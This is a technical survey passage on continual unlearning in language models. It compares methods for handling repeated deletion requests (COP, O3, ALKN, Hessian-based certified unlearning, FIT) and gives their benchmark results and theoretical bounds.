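Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, used NPO and training on retained data to make Phi-1.5 forget 20 TOFU authors in five requests. The first request lowered the model's utility, a combined score for knowledge it should keep, from 0.524 to 0.482. The fifth lowered it from 0.309 to 0.184, a drop about three times as large. When they started from the original model for each request, a similar amount of forgetting did less damage, so the larger drop wasn't simply due to the later authors being harder to delete.

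They also found that the model had partly forgotten the later authors before their deletion was requested. This makes gradient ascent more destructive, since its steps grow as the correct answer becomes less likely. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove that, if two forget sets are suitably similar and have the same labels, deleting one first means that the same number of ascent steps changes the model more when deleting the other.

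Separating the activations for the forget set from those for retained knowledge can slow the damage. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied SimNPO to four successive requests to delete BBC news. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. With an added loss that separates the activations, it fell only from 0.423 to 0.410, but the forgetting score also dropped, from 0.839 to 0.604.

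A developer could avoid applying one deletion on top of another by returning to the original model and deleting everything requested so far in one run. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes this option. But the developer would have to keep all the forget sets, including data that people had asked it to erase.

### Protecting earlier deletions

Belieni and colleagues treat the forgetting achieved by each request as settled. If $L_i$ is the deletion loss for request $i$ and $\theta_i$ are the weights just after it, later updates should satisfy

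$$|L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_i)|\le\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is a small tolerance. The limit applies in both directions because a change could restore the deleted answer or push the model further than necessary.

Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), approximates this condition by using Gradient Projection Memory to protect deleted material instead of old tasks. After each request, COP runs the forget set through the resulting model and adds the strongest new activation directions in each layer, up to a fixed limit, to a stored basis. It then projects the updates for later requests away from that basis. COP stores neither the forget sets nor their gradients.

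The projection also applies to the gradient of the retain loss, because training on retained examples can bring back a deleted answer, as it did for $x_f$. Restoring $x_q$ without bringing back $x_f$ then takes a longer step, as in the earlier repair example.

Belieni and colleagues tested COP on TOFU with five deletion requests of two authors each. The table shows their results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Extraction strength is measured over all ten deleted authors. "Refusal training" teaches the model to answer "I don't know".

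| Method | Utility after request 1 | Utility after request 5 | Extraction strength after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.89 |
| Gradient difference | 0.641 | 0.224 | 0.03 |
| Gradient difference + COP | 0.641 | 0.566 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 0.05 |
| NPO + COP | 0.614 | 0.571 | 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.08 |
| SimNPO + COP | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.09 |
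| Refusal training | 0.634 | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Refusal training + COP | 0.635 | 0.477 | 0.11 |

COP has nothing to protect during the first request, so the two NPO models differ at that point because they were tuned separately. The decline between the first and fifth requests is more informative. Utility fell by 0.202 for NPO alone and by 0.043 for NPO with COP.

The results on real people from RWKU were less uniform. Over five deletion requests, each covering four people, SimNPO's utility fell from 0.724 to 0.620 without COP and from 0.726 to 0.720 with it. NPO ended with almost the same utility either way, but forgot more with COP. These scores are a poor measure of damage relative to the original model, because the deletion methods trained on the retained questions that made up part of the utility score and so could raise it while deleting. The original model scored only 0.497.

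Protecting deleted material preserves other knowledge, possibly because the strongest activation directions for a forget set also carry much of the retained text, as Sondej and colleagues found for hazardous biology. If so, COP protects some retained knowledge by accident. Consistent with this, utility rose when Belieni and colleagues raised the limit on new directions from 16 to 256 per request. Protecting the same number of random directions would test whether the choice of directions matters or whether any restriction on the updates would help.

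### Two rival methods

*On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces O3, which freezes the original weights and trains one LoRA adapter to give refusals or random answers. A penalty pushes the adapter's directions for each deletion request away from those for the previous one. A detector compares each question with the deleted material and sets how strongly the adapter is applied. The method needs no retained data, but the deleted knowledge stays in the original weights.

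Gao and colleagues tested O3 on Llama-2-7B. After three TOFU deletion requests, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 15.5% on the deleted questions and from 85.8% to 84.9% on the retained ones. Belieni and colleagues found much weaker forgetting when they tested O3 on a 3-billion-parameter model. O3 kept utility at 0.639 but left extraction strength at 0.51. They suggest that its detector missed some questions about the deleted authors. On RWKU, O3 removed more knowledge but reduced utility to 0.062.

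ALKN, Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, changes the original weights by subtracting task vectors. It encourages the updates for each request to fall on different weights, takes smaller steps on weights that earlier requests changed, and softens the training targets for material the model has already partly forgotten. In their test on Phi-1.5, utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 over five requests, but it fell to 0.040 in Belieni and colleagues' test.

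Deletions that change different weights can still affect the same output. If one deletion changes only the first weight of a linear model and the next changes only the second, the second deletion still affects the output for $x_q=(0.8,\,0.6)$, which depends on both weights. But this can't explain why ALKN did so much better in one test than in the other, because the models, request sizes and tuning all differed. The tuning on RWKU also favoured COP, since Belieni and colleagues tried 90 configurations of the COP methods, compared with 30 of the same methods without COP, 12 of ALKN and 9 of O3.

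### How the free directions run out

Each request adds at most $r_{\max}$ directions to COP's basis and removes none. After $k$ requests, a layer with $d$ inputs has at most $\min(d,\,k\,r_{\max})$ protected directions. If every request adds 256 directions, the limit used in the main experiments, a layer with 4,096 inputs has no free directions left after 16 requests.

Deletion becomes harder well before then. If a new forget activation points in a random direction and a share $r/d$ of the directions is protected, about $\sqrt{1-r/d}$ of its length remains available. The weight change has to grow in inverse proportion to produce the same effect:

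| Requests already processed | Directions protected | Length still available | Weight change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2,048 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3,072 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 15 | 3,840 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0 | Impossible |

Real requests may be harder than this, because they often resemble one another. A new author's activations could lie mostly within the directions protected for earlier authors, even if half the layer is still free. Even a near-duplicate request can use up many directions, because COP keeps a chosen share of whatever part of the new activations the basis doesn't cover, however small that part is.

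Belieni and colleagues found that extraction strength after five requests hardly changed as they raised the limit to 256, so lack of room did not prevent the later deletions in that short sequence. A lower limit would allow a longer sequence but would leave more of each earlier deletion unprotected.

### When an earlier deletion should change

Perfectly protecting earlier deletions can be wrong if the goal is to match a retrained model. Suppose the linear model learned to output 1 for both $x_f$ and $x_q$. As before, a model retrained without $x_f$ would still output 0.8 on $x_f$. If the next request deletes $x_q$ too, a model retrained from zero without either example would output 0 on both. COP would keep the output on $x_f$ at 0.8 because it protects the result of the first deletion.

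Certified unlearning uses the retrained model as its standard throughout. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, extend it to a model that learns tasks in sequence and sometimes has to delete whole earlier tasks. The retrained model learns the same sequence without the deleted tasks. Let $\tilde w$ be the published weights after deletion and $\tilde w_{\text{re}}$ the retrained weights, both with random noise added. The deletion is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $O$ of possible weights,

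$$\Pr(\tilde w\in O)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(\tilde w_{\text{re}}\in O)+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who sees the published weights can hardly tell whether they came from deletion or retraining.

To obtain the certificate, the developer first needs an upper bound $\gamma$ on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. The developer then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\gamma\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ to each weight to hide the difference. A looser bound requires more noise, which makes the model's answers worse.

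Let $\bar F$ be the average expected loss on retained tasks and $w_{\text{re}}$ the retrained weights without noise. Before averaging over the data and noise, the total excess risk splits into

$$\bar F(\tilde w)-\min_w\bar F(w)=\big[\bar F(\tilde w)-\bar F(w_{\text{re}})\big]+\big[\bar F(w_{\text{re}})-\min_w\bar F(w)\big].$$

The unlearning part, $\bar F(\tilde w)-\bar F(w_{\text{re}})$, is collateral damage measured against the retrained model. The learning part is the loss from learning the retained tasks in sequence instead of finding the best weights for all of them together.

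### Protection against forgetting can preserve what should go

Hu, Duan and Zhang study a simple form of continual learning that adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w_{\text{previous}}\|^2$ to each new task's loss. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights closer to those from earlier tasks. Their gradient-based deletion method makes no correction for the deleted task. It relies on later training to reduce the task's influence and adds noise to hide the rest. If the model has learned $m$ retained tasks since the deleted one, the remaining influence is at most

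$$\gamma=\frac{L}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\right)^m,$$

where $L$ limits the slope of the loss and $\mu$ is a lower bound on its curvature. With $L=\mu=1$, this gives:

| Retained tasks learned since | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

With the stronger penalty, each task changes the weights less, but its influence lasts longer. This makes an old task harder to delete and a recent one easier.

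In the CIFAR-100 experiments, a larger $\lambda$ reduced the overall unlearning error but also lowered accuracy, because the network learned new tasks less well. Learning and deletion did conflict, but stronger protection didn't always make deletion harder. The lowest measured curvature was −0.8. When $\mu$ is negative, the fraction in the formula exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that a task's influence fades.

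### Correcting the weights with curvature

The Hessian-based method estimates what remains of a deleted task and removes it. While learning task $s$, it stores the reverse of the weight change, $\Delta_s=w_{s-1}-w_s$, and an approximate Hessian $\hat H_s$. For a single deletion, it adds

$$\left[\prod_{i>s}\lambda(\hat H_i+\lambda I)^{-1}\right]\Delta_s$$

to the current weights, where the product covers the retained tasks learned since. For example, suppose the deleted task raised a weight by 0.4 and two later tasks each halved its influence. The method then subtracts 0.1. For repeated requests, further terms correct for earlier deletions.

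Hu, Duan and Zhang tested this on 30 sequential tasks made from CIFAR-100. They froze most of a pretrained image network and trained only its final layers, which had 419,684 weights. The table shows the final distance from the retrained weights and the peak memory use. Gauss–Newton and diagonal are two ways of approximating the Hessian, and the hybrid versions discard older curvature records after each request.

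| Method | Distance from retrained weights | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 932 |
| Gradient-based | 0.0835 | 974 |
| Gauss–Newton | 0.0087 | 5,679 |
| Diagonal | 0.0094 | 1,130 |
| Hybrid Gauss–Newton | 0.0463 | 2,232 |
| Hybrid diagonal | 0.0451 | 1,114 |

The diagonal method was almost as accurate as Gauss–Newton and used a fifth of the memory. Its hybrid version saved only another 16 MB and made the error nearly five times as large. All the deletion methods took less than a third as long as retraining. After certified noise was added, the Hessian-based methods kept accuracy close to that of retraining, while the gradient-based method was much more sensitive to a loose bound.

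The order of requests also affected the error. When the researchers deleted the same tasks in two orders, the final Gauss–Newton error was about twice as large in the order where some requests were to delete tasks learned before the previous deletion. The error was larger because the influence of those tasks had already passed through an earlier correction.

These guarantees assume that the loss has bounded slope and curvature and that the weights stay within a fixed region. The experiments also used $\varepsilon=8$, which allows some outcomes to be nearly 3,000 times as likely after deletion as after retraining. Even with this loose setting and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the total length of the noise is about 430 times $\gamma$ for the trained layers. For a model with 7 billion trainable weights, it would be about 55,000 times $\gamma$, so the bound would have to be far tighter for the noise to do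 the same amount of damage.

The basic certificate covers only the published model. The developer keeps a noise-free version for further training, and that version may still contain deleted information. Hu, Duan and Zhang also give a stronger guarantee that covers this internal model, but the noise then carries over into later tasks and compounds. With the experimental settings and a 1% chance of failure, the formula multiplies the bound by about 1.8 million for each later request, so the bound gives almost no information about a long sequence.

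### Hundreds of requests

COP and the Hessian-based methods both reduce accumulated error by keeping a compact record of the past. However, COP leaves fewer directions for later requests to use, and the Hessian-based methods need memory to store their record. Neither has been tested on a large language model over a long stream of requests. Belieni and colleagues used at most 3 billion weights and five requests, while Hu, Duan and Zhang trained only the final layers of an image classifier.

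Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, went much further, with 300 deletion requests on models of up to 14 billion weights. Their method, FIT, skips redundant text, chooses a gentler or more aggressive deletion method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that seem most relevant. They scored retained knowledge by how closely the model matched one fine-tuned only on the retain set, with 1 as a perfect match. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent scored zero by request 60. FIT scored 0.88 after 60 requests and 0.71 after both 120 and 300. ALKN's score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 between requests 60 and 300, without the early collapse that Belieni and colleagues saw.

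Damage therefore doesn't have to grow with every request. FIT's MMLU score was also only 0.4 points below the reference model's, although an average could hide losses in subjects close to the deleted material. Xu and colleagues didn't test COP or a certified method. To process 300 requests without filling a layer of 4,096 inputs, COP could add only about 13 directions per request, fewer than the smallest limit Belieni and colleagues tried.
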